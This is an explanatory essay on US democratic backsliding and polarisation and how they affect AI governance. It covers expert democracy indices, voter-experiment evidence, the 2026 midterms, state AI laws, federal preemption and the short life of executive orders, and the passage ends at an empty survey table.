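# Political polarisation, democratic backsliding and the governance of powerful AI

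## What do backsliding and polarisation mean, and where does the United States stand?

Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening, usually by elected leaders, of elections, courts, the press and other limits on power. Political polarisation is the division of a society into opposed camps, which may disagree about policy, dislike one another, or both. Both matter for artificial intelligence because most of the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, are American. The American government therefore has more say than any other over how those companies work, and changes in how it makes decisions, or in who can block them, may affect how safely the world handles the technology. Powerful AI may also worsen backsliding, since it could give a government new ways to watch, persuade and coerce people.

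### The terms

Poland after 2015 is a typical case of backsliding. After the Law and Justice party won a fair election, the president, its ally, refused to swear in judges whom the outgoing parliament had chosen for the constitutional court, and the party took control of public television. Its leaders said they were reforming institutions that had never properly broken with communism. Elections continued, and the party lost its majority in 2023. Backsliding does not include sudden military takeovers, such as the coups in Burkina Faso in 2022 and Niger in 2023.

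Executive aggrandisement is the kind of backsliding in which an elected leader removes checks on the executive one by one, often by lawful means. These checks include courts, legislatures, independent agencies, elections, the press and any official who can refuse or reverse an executive's act. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo brought the term into wide use in 2016. In El Salvador in 2021, a legislature controlled by President Nayib Bukele's party dismissed the judges of the constitutional chamber. Their replacements ruled that he could stand for a second consecutive term, and in 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits. His supporters point to the collapse in gang violence and his landslide re-election in 2024, which is partly why such cases are hard to judge from outside.

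Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way coined the term "competitive authoritarianism" for systems that hold real elections but give those in power such large, unfair advantages that the opposition can win only against the odds. Mauritius came close to this. Its government censored the media, harassed journalists and tapped telephones, and *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) places the country in a grey zone just inside autocracy by 2023. The opposition still won the 2024 election and took office.

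Polarisation comes in two kinds. Ideological polarisation is the distance between the parties' policy positions. In the 43-day shutdown of the US government in late 2025, for example, Democrats wanted to renew expiring health insurance subsidies and restrain the president's control of spending, Republicans did not, and neither would pass the other's budget. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters as people. The best-known illustration comes from *Affect, Not Ideology* (Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes, 2012). In 1960 about one American in twenty said they would mind if their child married a supporter of the other party; by 2010 about half of Republicans and a third of Democrats said so. Researchers disagree over whether either kind of polarisation causes backsliding.

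### Who decides about AI

Transformative AI means AI able to change society as much as the industrial revolution did, chiefly by doing most human work. AI governance is the set of laws, agencies, company rules and agreements that determine how AI is built and used. In the United States, companies make most of the decisions about what to train, how to test it, when to release it and to whom. The executive buys AI for the armed forces and the civil service, controls exports of advanced chips, and issues orders that the next president can withdraw. In 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his administration said that such rules held back American innovation. Congress can pass laws that bind every company, but it has legislated little on frontier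 AI. Courts decide whether an agency has the powers it claims. States have moved faster than Congress. In 2025 California passed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Congress could override it through federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

Apart from the companies, these are the institutions whose independence is at issue in any argument about backsliding. The two subjects might therefore be connected, through three possible causal routes.

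One claim is that politics affects AI governance. A Congress that does not question the president about spending is unlikely to question him about how the Pentagon uses a language model, and two parties that cannot agree on a budget may not agree on a licensing regime for AI either. Evidence for this claim would have to show that AI oversight changed after polarisation or checks on the executive changed, and that it changed more than it would have otherwise.

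AI can also affect politics. Governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. An AI system that reads every message, or does the work of a reluctant official, makes governments less dependent on them. AI might also divide voters, or help them become better informed. Evidence for these effects would have to distinguish what AI has done from what governments could already do without it.

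The remaining possibility is that weak checks on the president and weak AI rules have a common cause, and concentrated wealth is the obvious candidate. If a few very rich people want both a strong president and light regulation of AI, the two will occur together even though neither caused the other. Elon Musk owns an AI company and others with large government contracts. According to *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), the annual survey by Freedom House, a pro-democracy research group in Washington, he reportedly spent more than $280 million on the campaigns of Trump and his allies in 2024, took a prominent role in the new administration, and threatened to fund challengers to members of Congress who did not support his priorities. But political spending does not always succeed. Musk also spent millions in 2025 trying to defeat a liberal candidate for Wisconsin's supreme court, and she won.

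All of these could be true at once. Telling them apart first requires knowing whether checks have weakened, and by how much.

### How researchers measure backsliding

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, publishes the *Democracy Report*. It asks country experts a fixed set of questions, such as whether the legislature would investigate if the executive broke the law, and they answer mostly on scales from 0 to 4. Several experts answer each question, and a statistical model combines their answers, correcting for raters who are habitually strict or lenient.

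The best-known result is the Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. It joins an electoral index E (free elections, free speech, free association) to a liberal component L (legislative and judicial limits on the executive, civil liberties, the rule of law). V-Dem's codebook gives the formula:

LDI = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

Half of the index's weight is on the product of its two parts, E and L, so losses compound. If both parts fall from 0.9 to 0.8, the index falls further, from about 0.82 to 0.66. A dramatic drop in the index can therefore reflect smaller declines in its parts.

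Freedom House scores countries out of 100, with 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. External analysts propose scores based on news reports, local contacts and other material, and advisers and regional specialists vet them. Freedom House describes the published score as a consensus. Since 2017, Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, has asked academic experts and members of the public to rate American democracy from 0 to 100, and it reports the average. Its recent figures come from *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026).

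| Measure | Scale | Earlier values for the US | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index (Nord and colleagues) | 0 to 1 | 0.85 before Trump's first term; 0.73 at its end; 0.79 in 2023; 0.75 in 2024 | 0.57 for 2025 |
| Freedom in the World (Freedom House) | 0 to 100 | 84 for 2024 | 81 for 2025 |
| Expert ratings (Bright Line Watch) | 0 to 100 | 67 in November 2024; 53 in April 2025; 57 in February–March 2026 | 60 in July 2026 |

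All three measures show US democracy declining, but they differ widely on how much. On V-Dem's index, the United States lost 24% of its score in one year and fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. Nord and colleagues calculate that a comparable fall took Viktor Orbán more than four years in Hungary and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan about a decade in Turkey, and they no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy. Freedom House took off three points and still rates the country Free, but the drop was the joint-steepest among the 88 countries in that category and left the US score at its lowest since the 100-point scale began in 2002, as reported in L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026). The decline began before Trump's first term, and Freedom House counts a net loss of 12 points since 2005. Bright Line Watch's experts, whose ratings reach into 2026, have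 restored half of the 14 points they deducted in the first months of Trump's second term.

Much of the fall in the United States' V-Dem score comes from weaker congressional checks on the executive. V-Dem's measure of legislative constraints fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, while judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Experts rated oversight of the executive at 3.2 for 2023 and 1.4 for 2025, on a scale of 0 to 4. The clearest example is spending. The administration withheld money that Congress had appropriated, and in August 2025 it cancelled billions of dollars of foreign aid through a "pocket rescission", a request to Congress made so late in the budget year that the money lapses before Congress can act. Administration officials hold that a president may decline to spend money he thinks wasteful, and that the 1974 law against doing so is unconstitutional. Opponents called the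 rescission illegal. Freedom House notes that the Supreme Court let it proceed without ruling on the merits.

The part of V-Dem's index that covers elections did not change in 2025, because experts score those questions only in election years. It still reflects the 2024 election, which Nord and colleagues regard as free and fair. The 2026 midterms will provide the first new evidence for this part of the index.

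### Can expert scores be trusted?

All of these numbers rest on somebody's judgement. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng instead used indicators that need little or no judgement, such as whether ruling parties lose elections and by how much. They found scant evidence of a worldwide decline over the previous decade, although expert-based indices showed one. They considered two explanations for the difference. Experts may have become more pessimistic because they read about backsliding everywhere and then see it in the country they are scoring, or leaders may have turned to subtler methods that simple counts miss. Little and Meng did not rule out the second explanation, but they argued that the existing evidence did not justify the confidence with which people described a global crisis.

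Carl Henrik Knutsen and co-authors, several of whom run V-Dem and so have a stake in the answer, replied in the same year. They argued that the "objective" indicators cover a narrow slice of democracy, mostly elections, and that an incumbent's defeat is an odd measure of it, because a popular government can win fairly for years and an autocrat can miscalculate and lose. Compiling such indicators also takes more judgement than the word "objective" suggests. To check whether experts had become gloomier, they looked in V-Dem's own data for signs that raters had grown stricter over time and reported finding almost none.

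Knutsen and co-authors seem to be right about what the simple indicators leave out. Executive aggrandisement consists largely of changes that a count of lost elections would miss, such as a court that stops ruling against the government. But a weaker version of Little and Meng's point still holds, that a sharp movement in an expert index is worth checking against something countable. Their finding also concerns the world average, so it doesn't settle whether any one country has declined.

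Freedom House records more than 220 executive orders in the United States in 2025, more than in the whole of Trump's first term. Nord and colleagues compare these with 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters. The House of Representatives held 362 votes that year, its second-lowest number since 2001. These figures fit the experts' description of a president who acts while the legislature mostly does not, though they don't prove that anyone broke a rule.

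### Those who say the United States is not backsliding

The most common objection is that the experts are biased. American political scientists lean heavily towards the Democrats, and *Experts say democracy is eroding but their bias is showing*, a conservative commentary on Bright Line Watch published by Liberty Nation, argues that the ratings reflect their politics. It notes that the experts' score fell from 60 in the winter of 2025–26 to 56 after American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The raid arguably bypassed Congress, but four points is more than Freedom House deducted for the whole of 2025, and it is fair to suspect that some experts were rating the president rather than the system.

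A constant bias among experts would keep scores low but wouldn't make them fall. A bias that appears when a Republican takes office could explain a fall, and both large drops on V-Dem's index came under Trump. But the later recovery from 53 to 60, also under Trump, is evidence against this being the full explanation. Ordinary Americans aren't neutral judges either. In the surveys behind Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency*, 96% of experts considered it a threat that Trump directed the attorney general to prosecute his political enemies, and 93% said the same of his call to "nationalize" voting. Approval of such acts was widespread among Republican respondents, especially those who called themselves supporters of Trump rather than of the party.

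The Trump administration argues that officials who wield executive power should answer to the president whom the people elected. An executive order of February 2025 put independent agencies under closer White House control on that ground. On this view, a regulator that nobody can dismiss is undemocratic, and putting it under the president's control gives voters back their say. The legal basis is the "unitary executive" theory, which holds that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president. The Supreme Court relied on a version of this theory in 2020 when it struck down limits on the president's power to dismiss the head of the federal consumer finance regulator, so Nord and colleagues understate its standing when they call it fringe. Trump's supporters add that the real abuse came earlier. Another order, from his first day back in office, accused the Biden administration of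 turning prosecutors and intelligence agencies against its political opponents.

Both sides accept that the president has taken more control of the executive branch, and much of their disagreement is about what democracy is. The change may count as an improvement if democracy means that the winner of an election governs, but it is a loss if democracy requires other institutions that can stop the winner. V-Dem and most political scientists define backsliding according to the second view, so a lawful and popular act can still count. The argument that accountability to voters justifies the president's increased control depends on voters being able to remove the governing party.

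### The midterm elections of November 2026

On 3 November 2026 they did so in Congress, where Democrats won control of both chambers. By 4 December Democrats held 260 of the 435 House seats, with two Louisiana runoffs due on 12 December, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Redistricting cannot explain a House margin that large, though both parties had redrawn maps to gain seats. At Trump's request, Republicans in Texas, Missouri and North Carolina drew new maps in 2025 that they hoped would yield about seven seats, and California's Democrats responded with one that could yield about five.

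The dispute over the conduct of the election began long before the vote. In March 2025 Trump ordered that voters prove their citizenship and placed state vote-counting under federal oversight, but a federal court blocked the order that October. The Justice Department demanded voter rolls from nearly every state and sued 24 that refused. The administration said these steps were meant to prevent fraud and voting by noncitizens, while Freedom House describes voter fraud as very rare in American elections. In July 2026 Trump dismissed the last three members of the independent commission that certifies voting systems, according to Issue One's *2026 election health check* (2026). Critics saw a pattern with precedents abroad. Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Strategy for Reshaping Elections* (2026) compares it with Orbán's Hungary, where the ruling party rewrote the rules before voting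 began.

America 2.0's *Election 2026* (2026), a newsletter's running log, shows that courts ruled against the administration repeatedly in the last week. The Supreme Court rejected Trump's request to keep some 20,000 disputed California ballots out of the count, with no recorded dissent. Lower courts blocked the Justice Department from demanding ballots in California and stopped the Department of Homeland Security from sending states its lists of noncitizens. Another judge dismissed a federal suit to delay certification of Alaska's Senate race, and the Justice Department appealed. Two days after the vote, America 2.0's *120th Congress* (2026) had found no county refusing to certify its results.

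Trump at first said he would accept the midterm results. Within a week he was asking on social media whether anybody really believed the election had been honest, and he blamed the voting machines. Most of his party did not follow him. Nearly all the Republican candidates who had built careers on denying the 2020 result lost, and they did so without alleging fraud, according to The Week's *The midterm rout could be the end of GOP election fraud claims* (2026). Truthdig's *Election Denialism Is Losing Steam, But It’s Not Dead Yet* reports that University of Washington researchers saw far fewer rumours than in 2020, though the number rose again after Trump changed his mind. Crosscheck's *Trump’s 2026 Midterm Fraud Claims Are Contradicted by Courts and Auditors* (2026) states that every certified audit confirmed the count. Crosscheck is little known, but its account is consistent with the absence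 of any serious legal challenge from the losers.

The result is strong evidence that elections still work as a check in the United States. It does not show that the parties competed on equal terms, since oppositions sometimes win despite unequal ones, as in Mauritius. It also does not reverse anything the president has already done. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026) reports that 70% of voters in an Associated Press poll wanted Congress to check the administration. Its majority can immediately open investigations and summon officials, the kind of oversight in which V-Dem's experts saw the steepest fall. Passing laws will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have, and the president can veto whatever passes, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats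 Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026).

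## Does polarisation cause backsliding, and can backsliding be reversed?

Researchers who think polarisation causes backsliding mostly argue that voters in a polarised country stop punishing breaches of democratic rules when their own side commits them. American voters took both chambers of Congress away from the president's party in November 2026, but this does not show that they were punishing such breaches, because the president's party has lost House seats in nearly every midterm election since the Civil War.

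### Why voters might forgive their own side

A voter may value democracy but also want her party to win. If a candidate of her own party breaks democratic rules, voting against him helps the other party win. The further apart the parties are, or the more she fears the other party, the worse that outcome is for her and the more likely she is to forgive the breach. Politicians who expect forgiveness then have less reason to keep to the rules, even if no voter wants autocracy.

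Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, put the trade-off into a formula. On a single policy issue, a voter's satisfaction with a candidate is

−a(x − p)² − δM

Here x is the policy the voter wants, p is the policy the candidate offers, and a is how much the voter cares about the issue. M is 1 if the candidate breaks democratic rules and 0 otherwise, and δ is how much the voter cares about democracy. Voters near the midpoint between two candidates will choose the more democratic one, whichever side that candidate is on. The band of such voters is δ/(a × d) wide, where d is the distance between the candidates. Suppose policies run from 0 to 10, a is 1 and δ is 4. With candidates at 4 and 6, everyone between 4 and 6 chooses the more democratic candidate. With candidates at 3 and 7, only voters between 4.5 and 5.5 do, even though voters care about democracy as much as before.

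Graham and Svolik surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,691 Americans in August and September 2018. Each respondent made 16 choices between two invented candidates for a state legislature. The profiles gave each candidate's age, gender, race, profession, experience, party and two policies, plus one further item, which was either harmless (serving on a scheduling committee, for example) or a breach of democratic rules. For instance, a candidate might want fewer polling stations in areas that supported the other party, or want the governor to ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed. The researchers assigned these details at random, so they could attribute any systematic loss of votes to the breach itself. The great majority of respondents had rated the same practices as undemocratic a few weeks earlier, so ignorance doesn't explain the results.

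On average, a breach reduced a candidate's vote share by 11.7 percentage points, from 50% to 38.3%. Party loyalty softened the penalty. When a Democrat faced a Republican, 63.1% of respondents backed their own party's candidate if neither had broken the rules, and 54.8% did if only their own candidate had, so about 13% of the candidate's supporters defected. Democrats and Republicans behaved similarly, and both penalised the other party's candidates more. The penalty was largest for candidates who wanted to prosecute journalists and among the smallest for those who wanted the governor to rule by executive order, which is closer to how executive aggrandisement usually works. Extramarital affairs lost candidates more votes than any of these breaches.

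Graham and Svolik then looked only at the most realistic contests, in which a Democrat and a Republican held policies typical of their parties. The penalty shrank to 3.5 points, with a margin of error from a gain of 2.6 points to a loss of 9.5. That range includes zero, so there may be no penalty in realistic contests. Even a loss of 3.5 points would rarely change who wins, since few seats in the House of Representatives are that close.

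People may treat invented candidates differently from real ones, so Graham and Svolik also looked at a 2017 special election for Montana's only House seat. On the eve of the vote, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter who had asked him about health care. Most absentee voters had already sent in their ballots, while people who voted on the day knew about the assault. The assault seems to have lowered Gianforte's election-day vote share by 3.6 points, judging by comparisons with the absentee vote and the previous year's election. He lost support mainly in politically mixed precincts, and still won. The test covered only 87 precincts in five counties, and assaulting a reporter is not much like weakening a court, but the result is consistent with the experiment.

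### Dislike or disagreement?

The experiment varied the candidates' parties and policies, but not how much respondents disliked the other side. In *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) varied that dislike in five experiments on 12,341 people, mainly using games in which participants exchanged money with a supporter of the other party. They estimated that the resulting changes in feeling were as large as those of the previous three decades in the United States. They found no effects on participants' support for democratic norms or on their reactions to information about their own representatives in Congress. Only answers to general questions about personal relations changed.

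The two findings are compatible. A voter may forgive undemocratic behaviour by her party's candidate because only that party offers the tax or abortion policy she wants, and liking the other party's supporters more doesn't change that. If so, ideological polarisation and party loyalty do more harm than dislike, and schemes that bring Democrats and Republicans together to talk may make them friendlier without protecting the courts. However, changing people's feelings for a few minutes in an experiment may not reveal the effects of dislike they have held for decades.

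Some evidence from other countries suggests that dislike does matter. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes an experiment in nine democracies. The researchers told a third of the participants that supporters of opposing parties have a lot in common, and asked them to list at least three similarities. Where the exercise worked, feelings towards the other side warmed by 3 to 10 points out of 100. Participants also became less willing to discriminate against opponents and more supportive of some democratic rights. In the United States these attitudes did not change. Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, suggests that American hostility may have become too entrenched for an experiment to reduce, and that it could still be harmful.

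That explanation is hard to reconcile with the findings of Broockman and colleagues, who did reduce the hostility and still found no effect on norms. The results elsewhere are also more mixed than Berntzen's summary suggests. The exercise warmed feelings in at most six of the nine countries, and in Italy several attitudes then moved in the wrong direction. Across all nine countries, participants became readier to accept the other party's right to stand for election, but they were no less willing to excuse politicians who break rules, which is the attitude the proposed mechanism depends on.

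Comparisons between countries can cover far longer periods than experiments can. In *The relationship between affective polarization and democratic backsliding* (2022), Yunus Emre Orhan used election surveys from dozens of countries and found that backsliding was associated with affective polarisation but not with ideological polarisation. That is roughly the reverse of what the American experiments suggest. In *Toward a Theory of Pernicious Polarization and How It Harms Democracies* (2019), Jennifer McCoy and Murat Somer compared eleven countries, including Hungary, Turkey and Venezuela. They found that no particular social division or type of constitution explained why a society split into two mutually distrustful camps. Societies split when politicians deliberately divided voters to win, and their opponents did the same or found no better response.

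McCoy and Somer's account makes the correlation harder to interpret. A leader who plans to weaken the courts has good reason to portray his opponents as enemies, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela, so hostility and backsliding may rise together because the same leader is causing both. Backsliding can also cause polarisation, because losing an election becomes more frightening once the winner controls the courts. An economic crisis could cause both. Researchers can adjust only for causes they have measured.

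Polarisation may also affect politicians more directly than it affects voters, and experiments on voters hardly test this. Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argued in *How Democracies Die* (2018) that polarisation erodes the unwritten rules by which rival politicians restrain themselves. American legislators also have to win primaries, where most voters support their party. Graham and Svolik found that these supporters were the most lenient towards the party's own offenders. A member of Congress who defies a president of the same party may therefore lose the seat, even if most voters in the district would approve. The collapse of congressional oversight in 2025 fits this account, though it has other possible explanations.

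*Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?* divides American scholars into those who expect dire consequences, those who doubt them, and a cautious middle. The middle position seems right. There is good evidence that many partisans forgive undemocratic acts by their own side, but much weaker evidence that they do so because they dislike the other side.

### How often do democracies recover?

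The best-known figures on recovery come from *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at V-Dem, the institute behind the Liberal Democracy Index. It defines a "democratic turnaround" as a substantial decline in democracy followed closely by a substantial improvement that is at least partly a reaction to the decline. In Zambia, for example, the government restricted the opposition and the press in the 2010s, people organised against it, and the opposition won the 2021 election. A turnaround that restores roughly the old level of democracy is called a U-turn. Nord and colleagues found 98 turnarounds between 1900 and 2022. Of all declines in that period, 48% became turnarounds, as did 70% of those in the last 30 years.

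The 70% figure includes coups and declines in countries that were already autocracies, so it is less encouraging than it looks. Nord and Lindberg (2025) counted only declines that began in democracies. About 80% of these led to a breakdown, meaning the country stopped being a democracy by V-Dem's definition. Many countries then recovered. These U-turns followed 46% of the declines since 1900 and 42% of those since 1994. The second figure may rise because some of the recent declines had not yet ended.

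Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, reply that many of these recoveries did not produce lasting democracy. More than half of the 68 U-turns up to 2022 began and ended in countries that were not democracies. The others often failed to last. Bianchi and colleagues took 21 cases since 1994 in which a country went from democracy to authoritarian rule and back, and checked whether its democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed within 0.05 of the restored level for five years. Five cases were too recent to judge. Of the other 16, only Mali and Malawi passed, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year. Before 1994, about four recoveries in five had lasted. Some of the article's percentages don't quite match its counts, but whichever figures are used, few recent recoveries have lasted.

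The implications for a country like the United States are less clear. All 21 cases had passed through authoritarian rule, and many had been weak democracies beforehand. Using data that end in 2023, Nord and Lindberg place Brazil, Poland and the United States in a different group of countries, where the decline stopped before democracy broke down. They found only nine such cases since 1900, eight of them in the last 30 years. Nine cases are too few to estimate reliably how long the recovery lasts.

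Nord and Lindberg also report that strong courts and long experience of democracy seem to make a breakdown less likely, and that voters usually end a democratic decline by removing the government at an election. They say legislatures can do very little once a decline has started. This may be too pessimistic about the Congress that meets in January 2027, because it will have an opposition majority, while leaders who dismantle checks often have a legislature that supports them.

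### Poland and South Korea

Poland shows how a recovery can stall. The Law and Justice party lost its majority in 2023, but the judges it had chosen kept their seats on the constitutional court, and its ally Andrzej Duda remained president. According to Bianchi and colleagues, the court obstructed the new government's attempts to make public broadcasting less partisan, and Duda tried to stop two bills that would have reformed the court. In June 2025 Karol Nawrocki, backed by Law and Justice, won the presidency for a term that runs until 2030. The prime minister, Donald Tusk, lacks the three-fifths majority needed to override a presidential veto.

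Tusk's government has therefore had to choose between waiting and acting on doubtful legal authority. In December 2023 it replaced the management of public television without first changing the law, and in 2024 it stopped publishing the constitutional court's rulings because it held that some of the judges sat unlawfully. Law and Justice called this lawbreaking, and some lawyers who had opposed the party's treatment of the courts were also uneasy. Bianchi and colleagues regard this dilemma as general. A new government must either follow every rule and leave its predecessor's appointees in place for years, or break the rules to remove them, which weakens respect for the law and gives the next government an excuse to do the same.

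South Korea recovered much faster. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, saying that an obstructive opposition and "anti-state forces" threatened the country. Within hours 190 members of the National Assembly, including 18 from his own party, voted to end it. The Assembly impeached him, the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him in April 2025, and the opposition's candidate, Lee Jae-myung, won the election that June. Yoon had no time to fill the courts with allies or rewrite the law, so Lee had far less to undo than Tusk.

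South Korea is deeply polarised, so those 18 votes also suggest that partisan forgiveness has limits. Graham and Svolik deliberately tested mild breaches that a party can defend as ordinary politics. Sending soldiers into parliament is harder to defend, although most of Yoon's party stayed away from the vote.

### Decisions that outlast a government

Bianchi and colleagues call the laws and appointees that survive a period of backsliding "authoritarian holdovers". Decisions about AI could survive too, and some would be harder to undo than the appointment of a judge. A new president can withdraw an executive order in a day but can't recall a model once a company has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone may have copied them. If a government dismisses the specialists who test frontier AI, its successor has to find and train replacements. A surveillance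 system that combines tax, health and immigration records will still work after an election, and the winners may decide to keep it.

Even a government that sincerely wants to protect the public can make a serious mistake in these decisions if no court or committee can question it. The greater danger is that a leader might use AI to prevent the recovery altogether, but even a normal recovery could come too late to influence important choices. In Nord and colleagues' data, the average turnaround came about five years after the decline began. AI can change a great deal in that time, as ChatGPT did not exist five years before the 2026 midterms.

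## How does polarisation affect the making of AI rules?

Polarisation could weaken AI rules in four ways. Parties that can't agree may pass no law. Presidents may then govern by executive order, and each may cancel their predecessor's orders. Voters may copy their views on AI from their party's leaders, and so judge safety questions by party loyalty. And if people come to see AI experts as belonging to one party, supporters of the other may stop listening to them. So far, the American record clearly supports only the claim about executive orders.

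### Deadlock in Congress

Since 2010 neither party has held the 60 Senate seats needed to pass most bills alone. Most laws therefore need votes from the other party, which should be harder to get the further apart the parties are. Congress has passed almost nothing on frontier AI, but it has also been slow to regulate social media and data privacy, where lobbying and rivalry between committees mattered too. The absence of an AI law therefore doesn't prove that polarisation prevented one, and votes in Congress are better evidence of its effect.

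In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to Trump's tax and spending bill. Republicans could have kept the moratorium without Democratic votes, because the bill's budget procedure required only a simple majority in the Senate. On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Supporters of the moratorium, led by Senator Ted Cruz, had argued that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies competing with China. Many Republican governors objected to losing the power to legislate, and Senator Marsha Blackburn worried about the effect on state laws that protect children and musicians.

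That vote was not polarised, but the senators were only agreeing to leave state law alone, which didn't require them to agree on what the rules should be. Congress had agreed on a rule earlier that spring, when it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Two House members voted against it.

A law on frontier AI has proved harder to pass, largely because of preemption. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A letter opposing the three-year override was signed by 203 state lawmakers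 from 42 states. In July the pair introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would stop states from imposing new requirements on these developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate businesses that only use AI.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate between the two sides in Washington in December. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, said that inconsistent state rules cost small businesses most and might drive some services out of certain states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, answered that states had acted because Congress had not, and that "three years is a lifetime in AI." Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy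 Information Center wanted Congress to copy the strongest state protections into national law. CCIA also claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption.

After Democrats won the House, Trahan proposed that the FRONTIER Act should leave stricter state laws in force. Obernolte has not agreed, and she may go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. This looks like polarisation, though a party that has just won both chambers would probably bargain harder in any legislature. The parties also cooperated that month. Two Democrats and a Republican became co-chairs of a new AI safety caucus in the House, and House leaders of both parties supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill.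 Lau and colleagues also mention an obstacle within the Democratic Party, where some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against a special committee on AI because it would take work away from theirs.

### The states act instead

Federal deadlock doesn't stop a state that one party controls from passing AI laws. Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in California, New York and Illinois when those states passed some of the best-known ones. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires safety plans and incident reports, as does California's September 2025 law. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI systems from providing psychotherapy. By CCIA's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131.

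A company that wants customers in California must obey Californian law wherever it has its offices. When polarisation keeps Congress from passing rules for frontier AI, a few large states can therefore write them for everyone, including people who can't vote there. Supporters of federal preemption consider this undemocratic. Opponents reply that a state law is better than none, and that Congress can replace state laws whenever it agrees on a federal one.

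### Orders that the next president can cancel

Joe Biden signed his AI order in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it less than 15 months later. New presidents do not always reverse such orders, and Biden had left in force the two AI orders that Trump signed in 2019 and 2020. AI may have become a partisan issue by the time Trump returned to office. But Trump's earlier orders mainly promoted research and set principles for government agencies, while Biden's placed a duty on companies, so Trump also had more reason to object.

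An illustration with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that power changes hands at half of presidential elections, and that a new president from the other party reverses an AI order 80% of the time. The order survives one election with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and two with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Suppose that the winners repeal a statute only 10% of the time. The statute then survives one election with probability 0.95 and two with probability of about 0.90. In general, the chance of surviving n elections is

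(1 − c × r)^n

where c is the chance that power changes hands and r is the chance that the winners reverse the rule. Polarisation acts mainly on r. If new presidents reversed only 20% of their opponents' orders, an order would survive two elections with probability 0.81.

But a statute has to pass first. On these numbers, a president who could attempt only one should prefer the order unless the statute had at least a 40% chance of passing (0.36 divided by 0.90). In a deadlocked Congress the chance is usually lower, so it makes sense for presidents to rely on orders even though they know orders are short-lived. Companies also know this, so they have less reason to spend money complying with a rule that may soon disappear.

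Trump has used the same method against state laws. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws were "onerous". Its stated reasons were that fifty regimes burden start-ups and that some states push developers to build ideological bias into their models. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC disputes that the president or the commission has the power to do any of this. Congress has enacted none of it, so a president elected in 2028 could drop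 it all as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's order.

Executive pressure can still have lasting effects. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. Before any court ruled, the state replaced the law with one that mostly requires companies to give notice when they use AI. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed both laws. He had voiced doubts about the first from the start, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive. But the case suggests that the illustration overstates how durable statutes are, because it counts only reversals that follow a change of power.

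### Do voters follow their leaders?

Recent polls find that most Republican voters support AI regulation, whereas most would oppose it by now if they simply copied Trump. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* both report national surveys from the summer of 2026. Two more polls followed in October: Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive group, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), which covered Georgia.

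| Survey | Sample | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
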